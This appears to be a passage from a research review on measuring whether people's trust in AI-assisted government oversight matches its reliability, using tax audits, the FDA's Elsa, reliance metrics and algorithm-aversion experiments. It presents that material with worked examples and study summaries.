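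Cutting audits by half spares many people a wrong flag, but it doesn't make the selection more accurate. If the agency in the earlier example flagged half as many files, chosen at random from its original flags, it would wrongly flag 2,475 instead of 4,950. Precision would still be 15 percent, and sensitivity would drop to 45 percent. Only the outcomes of the new audits could show whether the IRS selects people better than before.

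The IRS also has many more AI systems than anyone has studied in this way. GAO found 126 active uses of AI in the agency's incomplete inventory for June 2025. GAO also found that staff cuts had left the IRS short of people with the skills to support AI tools. Cohn (2026) writes in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the agency now has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

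### The tool and the people who use it

The reliability of AI-assisted oversight depends on the officials as well as the tool. If officials review all 5,850 flags in the first example and clear 90 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones, the process catches 810 violations and wrongly penalises 495 people. That means 62 percent of its penalties are justified. If tired officials approve every flag instead, the process wrongly penalises 4,950 people.

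Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists have documented it among pilots and in healthcare. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined being on a school board that had to dismiss one of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that human consultants had. All read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

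In the first two experiments, with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1 percent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when an algorithm produced the scores and 10.5 percent when consultants did, a difference that was not statistically significant. About four in five instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Among 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, 4.8 percent followed the algorithm and 8.6 percent the consultants. The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud. Those who did not know that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant preference for the consultants, which suggests that the scandal made the others more wary of algorithms.

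Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname. Members of the public dismissed her in 12.3 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent when she had a typical Dutch surname. Civil servants dismissed her less often when she had the Moroccan surname (5.0 percent) than when she had the Dutch one (8.3 percent). The scandal is again a likely cause, although civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey linked to their employer.

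The evidence for selective adherence to algorithms in particular is weak. Among members of the public whose score came from an algorithm, the gap was only one percentage point (11.6% versus 10.6%). Most of the overall difference came from the group with human advice, but the study was too small to tell whether the gap really differed between the two groups.

These results are mildly reassuring about officials who check an AI tool's output, but the experiments made checking easy because the contrary evidence was on the same screen and each participant made only one decision. An official who works through sixty flags a day has to find the contrary evidence herself, and after months of mostly good advice she may stop looking. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that work well. The decisions in the experiments also had no right answer. If the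 scores were in fact 95 percent accurate, the large majority who ignored them may have made the process worse.

A field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg comes closer to measuring a whole process. In 2013 and 2014, the canton's employment service used a statistical model to predict how long each newly registered job seeker would be out of work, so that caseworkers could give more help early to those at risk of long-term unemployment. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) analyse 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. Each caseworker saw the predictions for a randomly chosen half of her cases, so the researchers could compare how the same caseworkers worked with and without the model.

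The model was much worse in use than its developers had expected. Its predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' guesses explained 3.3 percent. Still, in about 60 percent of cases the prediction differed from the caseworker's guess in the direction of the actual duration.

Caseworkers responded to the predictions in the opposite way to the one intended. They became more likely to hold a second meeting within a month with people predicted to find work quickly, and those people left unemployment sooner. People at risk of long-term unemployment got no comparable increase in attention.

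Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. If the model predicts that someone will find a job in two months and he is still unemployed after six, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little. If the model predicted a long search, the caseworker has an excuse. A preference for easy cases fits the data less well, because caseworkers without the model did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work soon. The experiment did not vary what supervisors could see, so the blame explanation is still a hypothesis.

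Employment support differs from inspection, and the accuracy of a 2013 model is little guide to the accuracy of current ones. But the caseworkers' reaction had to do with their supervisors, so a better model might not have prevented it, and testing the model on past data could not have revealed it. Unlike most overseers, the Fribourg service eventually found out how long everyone was unemployed, whether or not the model had picked them out. A benefits department could copy the random assignment, but it would also have to investigate a random sample of claims to find out which group of officials made fewer mistakes.

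### The FDA's Elsa

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, launched an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review With Elsa*, describes how staff used it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, review clinical trial plans and identify high-priority inspection targets. In early reactions, some people thought it saved time on routine work and called it a "practical quick win". Others reported that it invented studies or misrepresented real ones, and some reviewers found it "clunky".

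In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Staff used to gather documents and put them into Elsa by hand, but now they can use Elsa to search the agency's data directly. Athni points out that an error in finding or combining information may now spread through a review instead of affecting a single answer.

The FDA's main answer to worries about accuracy is that people check the work. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, a note by a law firm that advises drug companies, quotes the agency as saying that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Officials have also said that AI is not currently making regulatory decisions, though they would not rule out its doing so later.

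Human checking may well catch most invented studies, since a reviewer can look up a citation in a minute. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reviewer has to read the source documents to confirm that a summary left out nothing important, and Elsa is supposed to save reviewers that reading. Checking also needs staff, and the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before it began rehiring some of them a month later. Athni adds that reviewers who rely on AI for synthesis may gradually lose the skill to notice its errors.

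Neither Athni nor Hogan Lovells mentions any published evaluation of Elsa's accuracy. Hogan Lovells wrote that the extent to which Elsa may invent citations or misrepresent findings "remains unclear". The firm does relay figures on use and speed, but these don't measure how often the agency is wrong. The health secretary told Congress that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers use AI tools, and an FDA official said that such tools make handling public records requests about 85 percent more efficient.

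An evaluation would not be especially hard to design. The FDA could give Elsa several hundred old applications, have experts count the invented citations, misstatements and omissions in its summaries, and publish the rates. To measure the whole review process, it could have some reviewers work with Elsa and others without it, then compare the errors in their reviews. It would have to repeat the tests often, because Elsa reached its fourth version in less than a year, and in that time the FDA replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini.

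The selective labels problem also affects inspections. According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA's commissioner said AI helps pick low-risk facilities for a trial of one-day inspections. Inspectors will probably find fewer violations in a day than in a week, so the facilities that the AI rates as low-risk will tend to look low-risk afterwards. The FDA could guard against this by sending a full inspection team to a random sample of them.

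### Questions without a right answer

All of these measurements assume that a right answer exists. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this assumption often fails, and that researchers apply calibrated trust to decisions it doesn't suit. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool matched its reliability, since it was right about the distance, but this doesn't settle whether she decided well.

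Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people can list the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, in which they can't. They argue that calibration makes sense only in a small world, because it requires three conditions. Someone has to know which outputs are correct. The standard of correctness has to stay the same, but an AI system's advice can change what its user wants. The question also has to be settled, because people who ask only whether to trust the answer can overlook the possibility that the question was wrong. They also object that many experiments meet these conditions artificially, by turning a large-world problem into a small one that participants can get right or wrong.

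Some researchers have used decision theory to define appropriate reliance more rigorously, by comparing what people do with the best possible use of the same information. Benk and Sokol respond that this works only after someone has specified the options and the value of each outcome. That seems correct, but it is less of a problem for oversight than for a personal decision such as a hiker's, because the law often specifies them. For example, existing rules determine whether a benefits claim is valid.

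Oversight tasks differ a good deal in how well they meet the conditions.

| Task | Can anyone establish the right answer? | Is the question settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a citation in an AI summary | Yes, in minutes | Yes |
| Checking whether a benefits claim is valid | Usually, after a full investigation | Mostly, by law |
| Choosing which tax returns to audit | Yes, with random audits | No, because the agency has to choose what kind of error to look for |
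| Approving a new drug | Partly, and often years later | No, because people disagree about how much risk a benefit justifies |
| Declaring an AI model safe | For specific behaviours that someone can test | No, because nobody can list every situation in advance |

The tax audits show that reliability can sometimes be measured for only part of a task. Once the IRS has decided whether to look for wrong credit claims or unpaid tax in general, researchers can calculate how well it finds them, but they can't use an error rate to determine which of the two it should look for. A citizen who objects to the IRS's choice isn't misjudging its reliability, and better statistics won't resolve her disagreement.

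The reliability of drug approval is harder to measure because some mistakes are never discovered. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, doctors will probably notice eventually, but if it rejects a safe and useful one, patients never take it and nobody finds out. The agency can measure narrower things, such as how often its reviewers overlook a safety signal in the documents that a company submitted. Similarly, an AI developer can plant a known fault in a model and count how often its audit finds the fault. This gives a detection rate for that kind of fault, but not for the kinds that nobody thought to plant.

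## How is trust compared with reliability?

Most existing methods for comparing trust with reliability come from experiments on single decisions, in which a person sees an AI system's advice and chooses whether to follow it. These methods suit officials who work with an AI tool, but citizens never see the advice, so comparing their trust with reliability requires other methods.

### Eight outcomes of a decision

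Suppose an official reads a benefits claim and decides whether it is valid. An AI tool then gives its own answer, and she makes a final decision. Her first decision, the tool's advice and her final decision can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found three ways of scoring these cases.

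| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional method | Appropriateness method | Dominance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
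| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the experiments used the traditional method, in which a wrong final decision counts as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong and as under-reliance if the AI was right. Every correct final decision counts as appropriate reliance, however the person reached it. Appropriate reliance in this sense is just accuracy, so an official can score well without looking at the advice.

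Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the appropriateness method in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and another ten experiments used it. The method scores only the four cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first. It leaves out cases where they agree and the person keeps her answer, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. It also leaves out cases where both are wrong and she then finds the right answer, because she relied on neither.

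The dominance method, which two experiments used, classifies all eight cases by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Its labels are confusing. For example, an official who follows the tool's advice and corrects her own mistake is labelled as showing "beneficial over-reliance", although most people would say she relied on the tool the right amount.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

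Schemmer and colleagues turn the four cases of disagreement into two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer, out of those in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the official disagrees with the tool on 30 claims. On 20 of them, her first answer is wrong and the tool is right. She switches to the tool's answer on 14 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 0.70. On the other 10, her first answer is right and the tool is wrong. She keeps her answer on 4 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that both measures would equal 1 for an ideal user.

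Adding the two numbers gives a quick test of whether the official can tell good advice from bad. Someone who followed the tool on a random 70 percent of disagreements would score about 0.70 and 0.30, and any other random rate would also give a total of about 1. Her total is 1.10, slightly better than chance, although 30 claims are too few to rule out luck.

A change in how the AI presents its advice can improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples of similar cases had higher relative AI reliance than those whose explanations listed only features of the case, by between 0.3 and 32.9 percent. But they had lower relative self-reliance than participants who saw no explanation, by between 1.0 and 24.6 percent. The examples seem to have made people follow more advice,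 both correct and incorrect, which relative AI reliance alone would not have shown.

Both measures require a decision that the person made without the AI, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real settings people see the AI's advice before they make any decision. An official who opens a file because the tool flagged it has already seen the advice. They add that people who write down a first answer may stick to it after seeing the advice.

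### Why agreement and accuracy are not enough

If a study doesn't record people's decisions before they see the AI's output, researchers can still count how often people agree with the AI and how often the final decision is right. Neither figure shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

Suppose the tool is right on 70 of 100 claims and two officials each follow it on 80, giving them the same agreement rate. One official makes 90 right decisions because all 20 of her overrides are on claims the tool got wrong, while the other makes 50 because all 20 overrides are on claims it got right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the range of possible accuracy narrows as people follow still more of the advice, until someone who follows all of it is as accurate as the AI.

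Schoeffer and colleagues express this as two sums. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which people follow right advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice. The AI's accuracy is the share in which they follow right advice plus the share in which they override right advice. Subtracting the AI's accuracy from final accuracy gives:

final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

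An official therefore improves on the tool only if more than half of her overrides are correct. If the tool is right 70 percent of the time and she overrides it at random, only 30 percent of her overrides will be correct.

Accuracy can also rise just because people follow more advice, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. An official who follows this tool on a random half of claims is right 50 percent of the time. If her manager tells her to trust it more and she follows it on a random 90 percent, she will be right 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

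*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which something similar may have happened. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people who saw explanations overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for people who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

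### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems. A person may follow advice too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it at a sensible rate but on the wrong cases.

One approach defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. It then calculates how well a perfectly rational decision-maker would do with the same information, and compares real people's performance with that.

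In an invented example, an official and a tool disagree on 100 claims, so exactly one of them is right each time. Sixty of the claims are typed, and the tool is right on 48 of them. The other 40 are handwritten, which the tool has trouble reading, and it is right on 12 of them. The official follows the tool on 80 percent of the claims and pays no attention to whether they are typed.

| How the official decides | Right decisions out of 100 |
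|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 40 |
| Always follows the tool | 60 |
| Follows the tool on typed claims only | 76 |
| Follows the tool on all 60 typed claims and 20 handwritten ones | 68 |
| Follows the tool on 80 percent of each kind (what she really does) | 56 |

The rational baseline is 60, the better of the results from always following the tool and never following it. The rational benchmark is 76, the best result anyone could expect from judging each claim with the available information. The difference of 16 is the most that the official and the tool can gain by working together. The right level of reliance is 60 percent, because a rational decision-maker would follow the tool only on the 60 typed claims.

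The official gets 56 right, 20 fewer than the benchmark. To split this loss, Guo and colleagues calculate how well a rational person would do if she had to follow the tool exactly as often as the official does. Such a person would follow it on every typed claim and on 20 handwritten ones, and would get 68 right. The drop from 76 to 68 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often. The drop from 68 to 56 is the discrimination loss, which comes from not telling good advice from bad. To make different experiments comparable, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the possible gain of 16, so the official's reliance loss is 0.5 and her discrimination loss is 0.75.

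Correcting only how often she relies on the tool would make her less accurate. If she followed it on a random 60 percent of claims, the ideal level, she would get just 52 right.

A manager who used the traditional labels would probably make this mistake, because 32 of the official's 44 wrong decisions come from following bad advice and 12 from rejecting good advice, so she seems mainly to over-rely. But if she can't learn to spot the tool's errors, she would do best to follow it every time and get 60 right. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published studies. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should rely on it more, but most of their losses come from accepting wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people should always follow an AI that is better on average if its errors are random and nobody can detect them.

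Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People with advice did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much.

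The reanalysis confirmed that participants relied on the AI more than the ideal amount, but almost all of their loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would have done little good. They needed help recognising which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding human judgement to the AI's, so the participants' failure to beat the AI is not very informative.

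In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a level of reliance closer to the ideal than those who saw the AI's prediction straight away, but they were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. This is a problem for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because collecting a first decision may change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

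The benchmark is hard to calculate when no two cases are alike. If researchers treat every case as unique, their hypothetical decision-maker has perfect hindsight, which exaggerates how well real people could have done. Guo and colleagues checked for this by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions held. They also acknowledge that discrimination loss may arise because the official misjudges the tool's ability or because she misjudges her own. To use the method, an agency would need ground truth for the disputed claims, including those on which the official overruled the tool.

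### Gap, calibration error and slope

None of these measures applies to a citizen who reads that her government checks claims with AI, because she has an expectation but no advice to follow. Researchers also cannot assume that stated trust and behaviour are interchangeable. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, which means their reports explained about 18 percent of the variation in their behaviour.

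Researchers can instead compare people's estimates of an agency's reliability with its record. Suppose four agencies are right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time, and surveys in two countries ask people to estimate these figures. The table shows the average answers.

| | Reliability | Public A's trust | Public B's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 1 | 60 | 75 | 40 |
| Agency 2 | 70 | 75 | 50 |
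| Agency 3 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Agency 4 | 90 | 75 | 70 |
| Mean gap | | 0 | −20 |
| Calibration error | | 10 | 20 |
| Slope | | 0 | 1 |

The mean gap is average trust minus average reliability. A positive gap means overtrust on average, and a negative gap means undertrust. Public A has a mean gap of 0 because it overtrusts the two worse agencies by as much as it undertrusts the two better ones.

Calibration error is the average size of the gaps, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. Public A's gaps are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so its calibration error is 10. Public B's trust is 20 points too low every time, so its calibration error is 20.

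The slope is the average number of points trust rises for each one-point rise in reliability. Public B's trust rises by 10 points whenever reliability rises by 10 points, so its slope is 1. Public A's trust never changes, so its slope is 0.

Only Public B's trust tracks reliability, even though Public A does better on both of the other measures. Researchers who reported only calibration error would conclude that Public A was better informed.

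A correlation can't replace the slope, because it can be perfect even when people who know which agency is best greatly underestimate the differences between agencies. If a third public rated its trust in the agencies at 50, 51, 52 and 53, the correlation between trust and reliability would be perfect, but the slope would be 0.1.

The slope for a whole public can also hide differences between individuals. A slope of 0.2 could mean that everyone responds weakly to reliability, or that one person in five is well informed and the others give the same answer for every agency. A slope of 0 could come from two groups of equal size, one that trusts reliable agencies more and one that trusts them less, perhaps because the groups support different parties. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask each person about several agencies and calculate a slope for each person.

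Errors in the reliability figures make the slope look flatter than it is. Suppose the four agencies each estimate their reliability by checking about 20 random cases, which gives a typical error of around 10 points. Public B's slope would then average about three quarters of its true value. Its citizens would seem to track reliability imperfectly only because the agencies had checked too few cases.

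### Scales that do not match

Trust and reliability can be compared for the two publics because both are percentages of the same thing. Many studies lack one of the two numbers or measure them on scales that can't be compared. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, notes that much research still reports only people's overall trust.

Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to work out which scores on a trust questionnaire are too low or too high. They showed people a short video about a technology and then asked how much they trusted it. One study, with 711 participants, was about police use of facial recognition, and another, with 227, was about paying by facial recognition. Beltrão and colleagues suggest that people who trust a system "completely" may overtrust it. This warning is sensible, but neither study measured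 how accurate the system was, which is necessary to identify overtrust. The researchers acknowledge that scores from different surveys are hard to compare, because the context and the choice of video can influence the answers.

Actual and perceived trustworthiness are also easy to confuse because researchers use the same word for both, as Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025). A study that relates people's trust in a system to their own ratings of its competence and honesty compares two opinions, which could agree even if the system were useless.

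Scoring both trust and reliability doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that continuously compares the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law. The software labelled them as undertrusting or overtrusting if the two scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by more than a set threshold, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.08 depending on the task.

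All 15 participants were classed as undertrusting the chatbot before they had exchanged any messages with it. The researchers set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They measured each person's initial trust with a questionnaire answered on a scale of 1 to 7, then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. The average was 0.658. To avoid being classed as undertrusting, a participant would have needed an average answer above 6 out of 7. Worries about privacy also raised the trust scores, because the researchers had not reversed the scoring on those items.

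An exam mark of 92.5 percent and a questionnaire score of 0.658 have no common unit, so the difference between them is meaningless. Ding and colleagues warn that such a gap "may reflect measurement incompatibility as much as actual misalignment".

Comparing an agency's published accuracy with a poll on how many people trust it risks the same mistake. If an agency is right on 90 percent of claims and 42 percent of people trust it, the public does not necessarily undertrust it by 48 points. The 42 percent is a share of people, and each of them might think the agency is right 90 percent of the time.

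Mismatched scales are less of a problem for tracking. If people give a more reliable agency a 7 and a less reliable one a 5, they have put the two in the right order. Researchers can then report that trust rises with reliability, but not whether it rises enough.

### Comparing several agencies

Haritz and colleagues write that public confidence in a technology has rarely matched its actual safety closely. To test this for AI-assisted oversight, researchers need to compare a whole public's trust with the records of real overseers.

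The most obvious way is to ask people how much they trust several agencies that do the same job, such as regional benefits offices, and calculate the slope of trust against reliability. The number of agencies limits what researchers can learn. Four agencies have 24 possible rankings, so a public that knew nothing about them would still rank them correctly one time in 24, or one time in six if there were only three agencies. Surveying 10,000 people instead of 1,000 makes the average for each agency more precise but does not make a chance match less likely.

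Trust and reliability may also rise together even if nobody notices how reliable the agencies are. Suppose a government gives more money to benefits offices in regions that vote for it. Those offices can afford more reliable tools, and residents trust the offices more because they support the government. Trust would then closely follow reliability across regions. If the money went to regions that vote for the opposition, trust could fall as reliability rose, even if people paid some attention to errors.

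Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only people who support the same party. They could also ask how much people trust an unrelated service, such as road repairs. If that trust follows the error rates of benefits offices just as closely, people are probably expressing a general opinion of the government or of their region.

People in different countries may also use the same scale differently, so a 7 in one country may express no more confidence than a 5 in another. Asking for percentages helps, as does having everyone rate the same invented agency with the same record. If people in one country give the invented agency a 7 and people in another give it a 5, researchers can account for that difference when they compare ratings of real agencies.

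### Following one agency over time

Following one agency through a change in its reliability avoids comparing regions or countries. Suppose an agency adopts a faulty new tool, its reliability falls from 80 to 60 percent, and trust in it falls from 65 to 58. Over the same period, trust in a similar agency whose reliability did not change falls from 63 to 60, so the first agency would probably have lost about 3 of its 7 points anyway. Dividing the remaining 4 points by the 20-point fall in reliability gives a slope of 0.2.

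This calculation assumes that everything else affected the two agencies equally. An election between the surveys could break that assumption if supporters of the winning party start to trust one agency more than the other. News coverage is a harder problem, because the public often learns about a fall in reliability from a scandal. Trust might have fallen just as far if the reports had been wrong, or if the agency had always been that unreliable and journalists had only just found out. To separate the effect of reliability from the effect of coverage, researchers would need to include some changes in reliability that received little attention, and some scandals at agencies whose error rates stayed the same.

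The timing of surveys also affects the comparison. Ding and colleagues' software lowered its estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness as soon as the researchers introduced a fault, but participants could react only after they had read and rated the faulty answer. The software could therefore record one step of overtrust that was just a delay. Citizens may take months or years to hear about a change in reliability, so a single survey soon afterwards could miss a later response. But when Ding and colleagues allowed for delay in their analysis of 25 faults, the person's trust had still not changed in 16 of them.

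People may come to understand a survey question differently even if its wording stays the same. Someone who thought of a simple scoring program in 2022 may think of a chatbot in 2026, and her answer could change even if her opinion of the agency's checks has not.

### Varying reliability and presentation separately

A randomised experiment can rule out partisanship and other shared causes. The obvious protocol to follow is that of Jacovi and colleagues, which changes a system's real trustworthiness. Benk and Sokol note that researchers usually then measure reliance, but a study of the public would measure stated trust. It would also have to vary how the system is presented, independently of how trustworthy it is.

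The simplest version has four groups. Each reads about an agency that is right either 60 or 90 percent of the time and that has either a plain website or a polished one with an official seal. The results might look like this:

| Average trust | Plain presentation | Polished presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Right 60 percent of the time | 50 | 66 |
| Right 90 percent of the time | 62 | 69 |

With a plain website, trust rises by 12 points when reliability rises by 30, a slope of 0.4. With a polished website, it rises by only 3 points, a slope of 0.1. Polish adds more trust to the unreliable agency (16 points) than to the reliable one (7 points). As a result, people trust the unreliable agency with a polished website more than the reliable agency with a plain one. An experiment that varied only reliability and gave every agency a polished website would not have shown these effects of polish.

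The researchers would need a large sample to detect the smaller effects. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 25 points, reliably detecting a 3-point difference between two groups takes about 1,100 people in each.

Researchers also have to decide how participants will learn about the agency's reliability. They could state it as a percentage or show a series of decisions along with the right answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews an experiment that varied both, and also varied the confidence score an AI model attached to each prediction. Stated accuracy and observed accuracy had a substantial effect on trust, while the confidence score had very little.

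Observation takes time, however. An agency that is right 80 percent of the time will get at least nine decisions right in more than a third of all series of ten. A participant who sees one of those series and rates the agency at 90 has used her evidence sensibly, but researchers who compare her rating with the true figure will count it as an error. They should compare it with the series she saw.

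Stating the percentage avoids this problem, but citizens rarely see such a figure in daily life, which is the usual drawback of vignettes.

To find out whether people respond to reliability when nobody tells them about it, an agency could introduce a more accurate tool at a random half of its offices and keep the letters, website and publicity the same everywhere. Researchers would then survey people who live near each office. If trust rose more around the offices with the better tool, the most likely reason would be an effect of the accuracy itself, such as fewer wrongly flagged neighbours. The agency would need many offices, because with only four, the two most trusted would land in the same half by chance one time in three.

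## Do people trust algorithms too little or too much?

Psychologists have mostly studied a simpler situation than AI-assisted oversight, in which a person chooses between an algorithm's judgement and a human's. Some of their experiments found algorithm aversion, a preference for the human's judgement even when the algorithm does at least as well. Others found algorithm appreciation, a tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is thought to come from an algorithm. Most of the algorithms were simple statistical formulas, far less capable than current AI systems.

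### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" in their paper of that name. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read the test scores, work experience and other details of real former applicants, then predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Participants chose whether the model's predictions or their own would count for ten official predictions, and they earned $1 for each one within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual result.

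Before choosing, three of the four groups practised on 15 applicants and learned the right answers. One group saw the model's predictions, another made their own, and another did both. On the official applicants, the model's average error was 22.1 percentiles, compared with 26.6 for the participants. They would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing themselves. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions chose it less often than people who hadn't.

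The result held in other settings. In two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, with 354 participants, the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions rather than the participant's own. Across all five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both the model and the human make predictions saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment the difference was not statistically significant.

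Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people give up on an algorithm more quickly than on a human who makes the same mistake. Seeing a model make mistakes reduced people's confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, but seeing a human make larger mistakes reduced confidence in the human in only one.

### A little control over the result

People may accept an imperfect algorithm if they can correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had scored on a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own, only 32 percent chose the model's. When they could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose to use the model.

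People were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its predictions, but the size of the adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47 percent chose a model that they could not change. That rose to 71 percent when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71 percent for 5, and 68 percent for only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't do much about a typical error of 17.5, but participants with some control still made better predictions overall because more of them used the model.

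*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a different task and examined whether showing people how a model works would have the same effect. The 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The model added up a separate contribution from each feature, so the researchers could show its entire logic in six small graphs. Only half of the participants saw the graphs.

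People were again more likely to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. Of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent chose to use the model, compared with 51.1 percent of those who could not change them. This difference of 23 percentage points is close to the 21 to 24 points in the earlier online experiment, but well below the 44 points in the laboratory.

Transparency made little difference. Of the people who saw the graphs, 63.9 percent chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles instead of 116, but that wasn't statistically significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect such a small effect on errors reliably. They suggest that people may have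 looked at the graphs without thinking about them, since participants saw them only once, before they knew they would have to choose.

These experiments test how to get people to use a model, which is different from getting them to judge it correctly. In the third experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people who could adjust the model were also more likely to believe that it was better than they were. Having some control raised their opinion of the model without improving it. This did no harm because the model was better than they were, but a little control might make people equally comfortable with a bad model.

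### The same advice with a different label

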